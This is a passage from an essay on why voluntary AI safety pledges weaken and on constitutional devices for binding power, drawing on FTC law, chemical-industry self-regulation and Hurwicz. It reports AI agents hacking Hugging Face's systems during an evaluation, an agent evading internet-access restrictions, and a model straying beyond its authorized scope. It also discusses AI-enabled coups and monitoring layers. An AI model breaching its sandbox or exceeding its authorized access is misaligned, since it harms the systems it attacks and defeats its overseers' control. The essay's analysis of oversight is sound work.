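Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons, technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said at the time that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas.

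In February 2025, Google removed the list. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, explained the revision in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals including national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and consistency with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These standards apply to how Google carries out a project and do not rule out any category of work in advance.

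Pichai was chief executive on both dates, but the market for military AI and the political climate around it had changed. Employees probably also had less bargaining power, since the 2018 protests had succeeded when AI researchers were scarce. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts do not show that Google has built weapons, but they indicate how much business is available to companies willing to work with the military.

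Google had published the pledge on its own website and could change it without the consent of the employees whose protests had led to it, so removing the pledge did not breach it.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. The commitment did not depend on what competitors were doing.

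Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this unconditional pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). The company instead promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

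Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the earlier policy's strongest safeguards without help from government or the rest of the industry, and that the political climate had turned away from regulation.

These reasons are serious and may be correct, but they also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong competitors and knew that a pause would let them catch up. The unconditional pledge was valuable because it covered the case in which pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and the revision removed that case. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the pledge was partly meant to shape expectations, by encouraging rivals to adopt similar policies and showing legislators that such rules were workable. By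 2026, it had either achieved this or failed to, so this reason for accepting the disadvantage of a pause had become weaker. Anthropic had the same chief executive, Dario Amodei, when it made the pledge and when it revised it.

Anthropic announced and explained the change, so outsiders could object before any breach occurred. Whether a safety framework should allow such revisions is a separate question, since a rule written in 2023 may not suit the dangers of 2026.

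### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected the accord's language on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump compared the document to "a constitution", while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start".

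The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unauthorized access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

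Accounts of the accord differ on how firm these obligations are. Mascellino and the National Law Review both summarize them as things companies "should" do, whereas Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says "must". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

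The accord leaves its key terms undefined. According to the National Law Review, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, sets no standards for an auditor's independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish audit reports. A company could hire a friendly consultant for a narrow review and still say it had complied. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

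The signatories made parts of the accord more precise at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3. The White House said they had agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by December 31, 2026 (CNA, 2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The wording was softer for the board committees, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by the same date to review compliance.

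The dates make a failure easier to detect. An outsider can ask a company on January 1 which auditor it has hired, and silence would suggest that it hasn't hired one. Outsiders can't check as easily whether a company aimed to hold a meeting. But the dates set no standard for the quality of the audit, and the statement CNA reported includes no consequence for missing them.

### Turnover, incentives or vagueness?

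| Promise | Time until it changed | Leaders in office | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Never formally withdrawn | Biden, then Trump | Government interest faded; compliance uncertain | Turnover in government, and vagueness |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 10 months | Altman at both dates | Reported shortfall; team dissolved | Changed incentives, with vague wording |
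| Anthropic's pause | 2 years 5 months | Amodei throughout | Amended | Changed incentives |
| Google's weapons ban | 6 years 8 months | Pichai at both dates | Amended | Changed incentives |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Too early to tell | Trump and the signatories | Dates added after two months | Vagueness |

Each of the three broken or withdrawn pledges in the table weakened under the chief executive who had made it, as keeping it became more burdensome. This supports the thesis's claim about changed incentives but offers little support for its claim about turnover, at least among chief executives. The sample is too small to show that turnover is harmless. Leading AI companies have kept their chief executives for unusually long periods, so there are few successions to study, and these pledges are well known partly because they failed.

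In general, the harder a pledge was for outsiders to verify, the sooner it weakened. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its computing power, and that pledge lasted less than a year. Public contracts and employee protests revealed much of Google's military business, and its ban on weapons lasted longest. Anthropic's pledge falls between the two, because outsiders could read the policy and the company's reports but could not fully judge whether its safeguards matched its models' capabilities. Commercial pressure could also explain this order, since Google made its promise more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, when far less money was at stake.

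### Restraint that nobody ordered

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that voluntary promises are not always empty. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on September 20, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. Anthropic also suspended external cybersecurity evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

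OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a WSJ report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The timing was financially costly. Basu reported that at the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

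No regulator had ordered any of this. But the August pauses are weaker evidence than they appear, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. In terms of the earlier calculation of what an incumbent stands to lose, detection had become almost certain, and OpenAI could have lost customers and faced lawsuits after a second attack. Basu also cites a New York Times report that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. By that account, private warnings had not been enough to bring about restraint before the attack became public.

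The shelved release is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and outsiders might not have noticed it until after the launch. The company was under intense scrutiny, but it could probably have released the model with a cautious safety report without immediate penalty. OpenAI seems to have kept an unenforced commitment to safe release despite heavy commercial pressure. It still decides when to resume training and what counts as safe enough, and it made these decisions under the same leaders, so the episode does not show what a successor would do.

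### Deception law as a backstop

A public promise can have legal force even without a signed contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

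Suppose Larkfield promises on its website that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, then releases an untested model while the promise is still posted. A hospital that chose Larkfield for that reason has relied on a false statement. Unlike an ordinary critic, the FTC could demand internal documents. It could also seek an order requiring Larkfield to honor its claim or stop making it.

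The FTC has often acted on broken privacy promises. In 2011, it alleged that Facebook had told users they could keep information private, then repeatedly shared it or made it public. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct, which turned a trust-based commitment into a structurally enforced one. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had violated the order and obtained a $5 billion penalty in 2019.

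The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this a promising way to enforce the White House Accord, because companies that publicize a commitment risk FTC action if they ignore it. It also welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors as a way to avoid the problems of government licensing. The National Law Review, however, treats the lack of independence standards for those auditors as part of the accord's main weakness. The two views are partly compatible, because deception law can punish a company that falsely claims to have an auditor but cannot easily punish one whose auditor is undemanding.

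The FTC, like any other regulator, can do little to enforce a promise that a company has already amended, as Google and Anthropic openly did. At most, a customer who relied on the earlier version might have a complaint about the period before the change.

Vague promises are similarly hard to enforce. The FTC would have to show what a reasonable customer understood by "robust" controls, and a company that promised only to "aim" for something can usually point to some effort. The FTC would also have to show that a promise was material, meaning that it was likely to influence consumers, and this may be difficult for promises about internal research. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker has reserved a fifth of its computing power for alignment work, as OpenAI pledged to do.

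Penalties for a first offense are often modest. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5, although it can seek fines for violating an existing order or certain rules. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common way of recovering consumers' money directly in court. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, but state attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws, some of which allow fines or private lawsuits.

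This gives the agency's leaders, whom the president appoints, a good deal of discretion. They could ignore a breach by a company the administration favors or pursue a minor one by a company it disfavors. Cato raises a similar worry about the accord, which sets no limits on the sanctions the government may use and so leaves the executive wide latitude to punish AI companies with little justification.

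### The chemical industry's experience

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer, and researchers have measured the results. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt. Members agreed to a set of principles and detailed codes on matters such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning.

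On paper, the program was more demanding than the White House commitments of 2023. But members assessed their own progress, and for the program's first decade the association did not require outside certification. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had not done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the program's members with other chemical companies. This was possible because a federal law required factories to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, whether or not their owners had joined the program. They adjusted for each plant's size and industry, so that a large refinery would not look worse than a small paint factory just because it was larger.

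Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a strong industry association, and that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. A poor performer could benefit from the program's good reputation, which all members shared, without paying for the improvements that were supposed to earn it.

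The comparison suggests caution about treating a signature on the 2026 accord as evidence of good practice. Unlike Responsible Care in the period King and Lenox studied, the accord includes external auditors, but the companies choose and pay them. It also has no equivalent of the toxic release register, which let King and Lenox measure what factories emitted. Wang and colleagues could score only what AI companies chose to publish about themselves.

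Later research on Responsible Care was less discouraging about accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that the program reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. In a companion paper, the same researchers found that members' plants did worse on pollution than comparable plants outside the program. One plausible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and obvious to everyone nearby, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors, who may never notice them.

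## How do constitutions bind the people who hold power?

Governments could have punished the chemical companies in Responsible Care, even though the companies' trade association could not. A national government usually has no higher authority to punish it, so constitution writers have looked for ways to make officials restrain one another. They have argued since the eighteenth century about which ways work.

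### Dividing power

In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu (1748) observed that people who hold power tend to abuse it and to push their authority as far as it will go. He concluded that "power should be a check to power". He distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out, and to judge crimes and disputes. A body that holds the first two can pass a tyrannical law in order to apply it tyrannically. A judge who also legislates can change the law to suit the case before him.

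A ruler's bare promise to follow the law is weak because the ruler also decides what the law is, how to apply it, and whether he has broken it. When different people make these decisions, the ruler needs their cooperation, or at least their silence, to break the promise.

Montesquieu also separated the power of "resolving", or making a rule, from the power of "rejecting", or annulling a rule someone else has made. He wanted the executive to have only the second power over legislation. With a veto, the executive could defend its position without writing laws. He thought the legislature should not be able to halt the executive's work but should be able to examine how the executive had carried out the laws, which amounts to a right of audit.

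Dividing power among several offices accomplishes little if the same group fills them all. In Venice, one body made the laws, a second executed them and a third judged cases, but the members of all three came from the same nobility. Montesquieu thought this made them "almost one and the same power". Larkfield would have the same problem if its founder filled the board, the safety committee and the legal department with old friends.

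### Means and motives

Several American states wrote the separation of powers into their constitutions after 1776, with disappointing results. Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 48*, called such written boundaries "parchment barriers". The essay is one of a series that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published to support the proposed US Constitution.

Virginia's constitution declared that the three departments of government should be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature nonetheless decided matters that belonged to the courts and routinely directed the executive. Judges and executive officials depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs, so they could not effectively resist.

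Pennsylvania set up a council of censors to investigate whether the government had obeyed the state constitution. Meeting in 1783 and 1784, the council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution required it to keep fixed. The council could not stop or punish these breaches, and Madison wrote in *The Federalist 50* that he knew of no case in which its findings had changed the legislature's practice. He also noted that some of the council's leading members had served in the government they were reviewing.

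In *The Federalist 51*, Madison proposed giving each office legal powers to resist the others, such as a veto, and giving officials a personal motive to use them. The motive comes from tying an official's own ambition to the rights of the office. A senator who cares nothing about a rule may still oppose a president who breaks it, because the breach makes the Senate, and therefore the senator, less important. Unlike a bare promise, which relies on the promisor's good intentions, this design relies on the self-interest of rivals.

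To preserve the motive, members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another or setting their pay. Madison allowed an exception for appointing judges, because the work requires unusual qualifications and judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses with different methods of election. Dividing power between the federal government and the states would add a second layer of protection.

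### Courts and protected tenure

People who interpret their own promises can usually conclude that they have kept them. Judicial review addresses this problem by giving courts, rather than the legislature, the authority to interpret the constitution. Hamilton (1788) argued in *The Federalist 78* that constitutional limits on a legislature have no force unless courts can void laws that violate them. He reasoned that the people delegate authority to legislators through the constitution, and that an agent cannot override the terms of his appointment. He also expected judicial review to restrain legislators before anyone sued, because legislators who foresee that the courts will obstruct an unjust law have a reason to moderate it.

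The US Supreme Court first struck down an act of Congress in 1803, in a dispute that began with a change of administration. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020), President John Adams appointed William Marbury as a justice of the peace in the last days of his term. Adams signed the commission formalizing the appointment, and his secretary of state, John Marshall, sealed it. But nobody delivered it before they left office, and Jefferson's new administration refused to hand it over. Marbury sued in the Supreme Court, where Marshall was by then chief justice.

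Marshall found that Marbury had a right to his commission and that the law gave him a remedy. But Marbury had brought the case directly to the Supreme Court under a 1789 statute, and Marshall held that this part of the statute gave the Court a power the Constitution did not allow. The Court therefore struck down the provision, and Marbury did not get his commission. In the opinion, abridged in the National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)*, Marshall asked why limits on power should be written down if the people they restrain may exceed them at any time.

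Marshall also wrote that an injured person can go to court when the law assigns an official a specific duty and individual rights depend on it. If the law leaves a decision to the executive's discretion, people who dislike the decision have only political remedies. A law telling a minister to "promote safe AI" is so vague that it would mostly leave people with political remedies. A hospital with a legal right to receive each test report within thirty days would have a much better chance in court.

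The case also shows how vulnerable the courts were. While Marbury's suit was pending, Congress changed the Court's calendar so that the justices did not sit again until February 1803. Madison, by then secretary of state, did not appear. Marshall's ruling gave the administration no order to disobey. The Court did not strike down another federal statute until the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, when it sided with slaveholders.

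An opponent of the Constitution who wrote as "Brutus" warned in 1788 that judges would have an "uncontroulable" power to decide what it meant. He also predicted that legislators would go right up to whatever boundary the courts drew. Hamilton replied to the first objection that judges could abuse their discretion in any case, so the argument would count against having independent judges at all. The second objection suggests that officials may come to treat everything the courts permit as acceptable, though it does not defeat judicial review.

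A court is a useful check only if the promisor cannot replace judges who rule against her. Protected tenure stops her from doing so. Hamilton thought any system of periodic reappointment would destroy judges' independence, because they would try to please the branch that reappointed them, or the public if the people chose. Montesquieu had instead wanted temporary tribunals of citizens, so that people would fear the office and not particular magistrates. He worried about judges' power, while Hamilton worried about their weakness, since they control neither the army nor the budget and need the executive to carry out their judgments.

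### Entrenchment and staggered terms

Even protected judges can apply a rule only while it exists. Marshall saw no middle ground between a constitution that ordinary legislation cannot change and one that the legislature can change whenever it pleases. Amending the US Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50. This entrenchment protects a rule from successors with other aims. It also helps with time inconsistency, because a government that regrets a rule after people have relied on it cannot drop the rule by itself.

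Hamilton accepted that the people may change their constitution, but argued that until they do so by a formal act, it binds even a majority that has temporarily turned against it. Democratic critics object that this lets past majorities govern present ones. Entrenchment also doesn't stop officials from ignoring or reinterpreting the text, so it depends on the courts, which in turn depend on it.

Staggered terms make it harder to replace all the members of a body at once. The seven members of the US Federal Reserve's Board of Governors serve fourteen-year terms, one of which expires every two years. A president needs four vacancies to appoint a majority, and if members serve full terms, the fourth comes about seven years into the presidency. Members often resign early, however, so a president may be able to appoint a majority sooner. Overlapping terms also leave experienced members in place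 to explain rules to newcomers. Larkfield lost that kind of knowledge when its head of testing and both her deputies left.

Staggered terms preserve an existing majority whether or not it deserves to be preserved. Montesquieu noticed this drawback. He wrote that if a legislature never ended and only filled its vacancies one at a time, corruption could not be remedied once it had taken hold. When whole legislatures succeed one another, people who think badly of the current one can hope for better from the next.

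### How parties join separate vetoes

Suppose a rule can be dropped only if a president and two legislative chambers all agree, and each would agree with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the probability that they drop the rule is 0.3³, or 0.027. If only one of them had to agree, it would be 0.3, so the two extra vetoes reduce the risk by a factor of about eleven.

Now suppose that half the time one party controls all three bodies and they act as one. The chance that they drop the rule is then 0.3 in those periods and 0.027 otherwise, which gives

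0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 ≈ 0.16.

That is six times the risk with independent bodies, even though the constitution's text is the same. The table covers different shares of time under one party's control. Its last column assumes that opponents of the rule make one attempt a year and that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others.

| Share of time the three bodies act as one | Chance of repeal per attempt | Chance of repeal within ten attempts |
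|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 43% |
| 25% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 16.4% | 83% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 97% |

The risk per attempt doubles if the veto players act as one even a tenth of the time. Adding more veto players does little to reduce it. A fourth that joins the others half the time lowers the risk per attempt only from 16.4% to 15.4%, while halving the time under one party's control lowers it to 9.5%.

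*Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Levinson and Pildes, 2006) applied this reasoning to the United States. Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress. The paper argued that they mostly defend their party, so they resist a president from the other party and cooperate with one of their own. In a lecture summarized in NYU Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes called competition between parties, rather than between branches, the central dynamic of government. One remedy the paper considered was to give the minority party in Congress stronger powers to investigate the executive.

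The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) agrees that parties check one another, but argues that the separation of powers has broken down when members of Congress object only to the other party's presidents. Under divided government, party rivalry may protect a rule better than independence would, because one side has a reason to refuse whatever the other proposes. This protection is weakest when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, which is also when a government is most able to break the rule.

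### England after 1688

The best-known historical test of these ideas concerns the English Crown's debts. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) studied the institutions that emerged from the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarizes their starting point, which is that a rule has very different economic effects when a sovereign can readily revise it than when the sovereign cannot.

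Before the Glorious Revolution, the Stuart kings demanded forced loans and often repaid them late or not at all. In 1640, Charles I seized about £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. In 1672, Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million that he owed to bankers. The courts offered limited protection because kings could dismiss judges. James I removed Chief Justice Coke in 1616, and Charles I removed Chief Justice Crew a decade later after Crew refused to endorse a forced loan.

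After 1688, Parliament, which already controlled taxation, gained influence over spending and the right to audit it. The Crown could no longer suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and Parliament kept the Crown's regular income low enough that the king had to keep asking for more. A 1701 statute secured judges' tenure during good behavior. North and Weingast also stressed that Parliament had just removed a king, which made it plausible that it would remove another who broke the settlement.

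North and Weingast cited the government's borrowing as evidence that the new institutions had been remarkably successful in making its promises credible. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2–3% of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40%. The interest rate it paid on long-term loans fell from around 14% in the early 1690s to around 8% later in the decade and 3% by the 1730s.

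Sussman and Yafeh, in a working paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, disputed the link with interest rates. They found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after the revolution. This premium is the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of not being repaid. For much of the eighteenth century, rates moved considerably with wars and political instability. If the settlement had quickly convinced lenders that the government would pay, the premium should have fallen sooner.

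The growth in borrowing is harder to dismiss, since lenders had never before trusted the Crown with anything like £17 million. But the government was also at war with France and needed the money more than before. Steven Pincus and James Robinson argue that none of the reforms in North and Weingast's account broke sharply with the past. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the revolution's importance by pointing to other constitutional reforms and arguing that earlier precedents did not make them less revolutionary.

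Party control explains part of the delay. In *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, Stasavage argued that whether additional veto points make a government's promises more credible depends on which interests control them, whether groups can form coalitions across issues, and who manages the debt. In Britain, landowners paid much of the tax that serviced debt owed to other people. A Parliament of hostile landowners could lawfully have voted to default. In later work, Stasavage linked the fall in borrowing costs to the long dominance of the Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors.

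This evidence supports a limited version of North and Weingast's claim. Parliament's new powers made it harder for the king to default, but lenders seem to have wanted to know who would use those powers, and to watch those people for some decades. Parliament still could not bind itself, as Law pointed out, but its creditors had allies inside it, which the king's creditors had largely lacked.

### Why legislators might want independent judges

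*The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (Landes and Posner, 1975) offered another reason why a legislature's promises may last even though it can repeal them. It treated a statute as a bargain in which an interest group supplies votes or campaign money and legislators supply a law. The group will offer more for a law that it expects to last. If judges followed the wishes of whichever legislature was sitting, a new majority could undo the bargain by pressuring the courts, without repealing the law. If independent judges apply the law as its makers understood it, the new majority has to go through the slow process of repeal.

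Suppose a testing statute is worth 10 a year to the hospitals that lobbied for it, and they value each year's benefit at 0.9 times that of the year before. If the law has a 70% chance of surviving from each year to the next, its total value to them is about 27. If independent courts raise that chance to 95%, the total is about 69. Legislators can therefore ask the hospitals for more in return for passing the law, which gives them a reason to tolerate independent judges, even though those judges will also uphold bargains made by earlier legislators.

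In this theory, an independent court protects good and bad bargains alike, a wasteful subsidy as much as a safety rule. The theory also predicts that legislators will value independence less if they expect to stay in power, because they can then protect their own laws. De Figueiredo's model of two groups alternating in office gives a similar result.

### Do written constitutions last, and do they change conduct?

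A single case such as England can be explained in many ways, so some researchers have compared many countries instead. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) collected data on national constitutions from 1789 to 2005. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate how a constitution's design and the events around it affect its risk of being replaced in any year.

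They estimate a constitution's life expectancy at about 19 years. If half of all constitutions fail by that age and the risk is constant, about 3.6% fail each year and 69% last a decade. That is higher than the 54% in the earlier example of Larkfield's promise, but by less than one might expect of a constitution. Constitutions lasted longer if their drafting and later politics included more groups, if they were easier to amend, and if they were more detailed. The finding on amendment complicates the case for entrenchment, because a country that cannot amend its constitution may replace it instead.

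These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier to write inclusive constitutions. Elkins and his co-authors adjusted for many political and economic conditions but could not assign constitutions at random. A constitution's survival is also weak evidence that rulers obey it, since a dictator may leave it in place because it does not constrain him.

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, Chilton and Versteeg (2020) studied obedience to constitutions directly, mainly by testing whether governments respect a right more once it appears in the constitution, after allowing for other differences between countries. They combined statistical comparisons across most of the world's countries with survey experiments and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia.

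Chilton and Versteeg found that constitutional rights to form unions, form political parties and practice religion were associated with better treatment in practice. Rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech and freedom from torture, generally were not. They argue that unions, parties and churches have members, money, lawyers and a strong interest in defending the right on which their existence depends, while a torture victim is often alone. Even organized groups could not stop a government determined to repress them, so Chilton and Versteeg compared constitutional rights to speed bumps.

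Some of the pattern may arise because rights are common where unions and churches are already strong. But the finding is consistent with Madison's complaint about parchment barriers. A written rule seems to matter most when people outside the government have the means and a lasting motive to insist on it.

### Separation of powers for AI

Some recent proposals would extend constitutional design to AI itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems have become centers of power and that policy should treat them as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and does not claim that AI is conscious or a legal person. It maps how economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power moves among the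 four actors, and proposes checks and balances among them, with authority spread over several levels as in a federation.

This map can reveal concentrations of power that a law about products would miss. Madison's mechanism is harder to extend because it relies on officials wanting to keep the powers of their offices, while a developer can retrain or replace an AI system whose behavior it dislikes. If Larkfield used its own model to check its conduct, it would repeat Virginia's mistake of leaving judges dependent on the body they were meant to restrain. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies, because their design depends on institutions that can already distribute power.

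AI may also weaken checks that constitutions implicitly rely on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could do that work instead, replacing thousands of partly independent decisions about whether to obey with a single decision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. That could preserve some of the check, provided that someone outside the government can verify how the agents will behave.

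Companies can borrow several of the older constitutional devices, each of which removes one way for a chief executive to avoid keeping a promise. Larkfield could give its safety committee the power to block a release but not to run the business. An outside body could appoint the members to staggered terms, and Larkfield could fix their pay in advance and allow their removal only for misconduct. The committee should enforce a specific duty, such as obtaining a signed laboratory report on the exact model before its release.

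The White House Accord of 2026 describes its controls as layers, but they have little of this independence. Suppose each of the four layers has a 0.3 probability of letting a dangerous release pass. If they judge independently, the probability that all four fail is 0.008. If they all defer half the time to a chief executive who is just as likely to let the release pass, it rises to about 0.15. The second case may well be closer to the truth, because the company selects the people in every layer. Both figures also assume that any one layer could stop a release. The accord does not guarantee this, so the actual probability could be higher.

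Madison considered dependence on the people the primary control on government and other precautions secondary. Companies have no equivalent control. Their directors answer mainly to shareholders, who usually want a return on their investment, while many of the people whom an unsafe model could harm have no vote. Outside groups can supply some of the missing pressure. If Chilton and Versteeg are right, a company is more likely to keep a testing promise when hospitals, insurers or unions have a stake in it than when it protects the public in general.

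A company also has no court of its own. Larkfield can set up a tribunal to interpret its safety policy and promise the members lifetime tenure, but the board that created the tribunal can normally dissolve it. Larkfield must put its safety commitments into a form that the state's courts will enforce, such as a contract, a charter clause or a statutory duty, if it wants a judge it cannot dismiss.

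## Who enforces the rules against the enforcers?

A statute could require Larkfield to wait for its outside laboratory, and a regulator could fine the company for going ahead early. But the regulator might not enforce the statute, so a court or a minister has to supervise the regulator, and each supervisor seems to need another. Wherever the chain stops, the last enforcer's commitment to enforce is trust-based.

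The classic statement of this regress is a line by the Roman poet Juvenal, *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "Who will guard the guards themselves?" In his sixth satire, from the early second century, the speaker's friends advise locking up a wife to keep her faithful, and he answers that she will plan ahead and begin with the guards. In 1899, an Oxford undergraduate named E. O. Winstedt found a manuscript with 34 extra lines, in which the guards sleep with the woman in return for keeping her secrets. Scholars still disagree about whether Juvenal wrote them. Later writers applied the question to police, judges and rulers.

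### Where the chain can end

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked whether the regress makes enforcement impossible. He shared the economics prize for work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Economists in this field look for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. Some of them thought rules with such an equilibrium enforce themselves.

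Hurwicz disagreed, because the usual analysis compares each strategy only with other legal ones, while people play what he called the "true game", which includes illegal ones too. A bidder at an auction who has no better legal bid may still gain by bribing the auctioneer. Enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones.

An infinite chain of guardians could not enforce the rules, because there are only finitely many guardians to appoint. But Hurwicz thought everyday observation showed that many rules hold reasonably well, and he described several ways the chain can end. One is a physical device that needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit.

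The chain of enforcers can also end in a person. Hurwicz coined the word "intervenor" for someone whose ethics rule out corruption and who has enough power, money or public respect to discourage it in others. Neither an honest clerk without authority nor a powerful judge who takes bribes is an intervenor. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, and Hurwicz read him as assuming that all guardians are intervenors. A society that relies on intervenors depends on the character of particular people, so it has to replace them whenever they leave office.

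Elections end the chain of enforcers without requiring anyone to be virtuous. If corrupt police officers answer to corrupt elected supervisors, voters can remove the supervisors. Voters have a reason to do so because they are the people the police are supposed to protect. The method works only if voting is free and the public knows and cares about the corruption.

In Hurwicz's last example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested and prosecuted. These officials were not elected, and they did not need to be selfless, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz did not claim that self-interest always leads to enforcement, and he gave Prohibition in the United States as an example of rules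 that nobody ever enforced effectively.

### Guards in a circle

Guardians can also watch one another. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched and the owner doesn't need a fourth. Hurwicz added that this works only if being watched makes the guards behave honestly.

Collusion breaks that condition. Suppose the treasure is worth 30 and three guards agree to divide it equally. The owner will pay 5 to any guard who reports a theft, but each guard's share is 10, so all stay silent. A larger circle is harder to corrupt. With seven guards, each share falls to about 4.3, and any one of them would do better to report the others. Schelling saw the same advantage in betting with many people instead of one. But the reward has to come from the owner, who is outside the circle and must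 be able to tell a true report from a false one.

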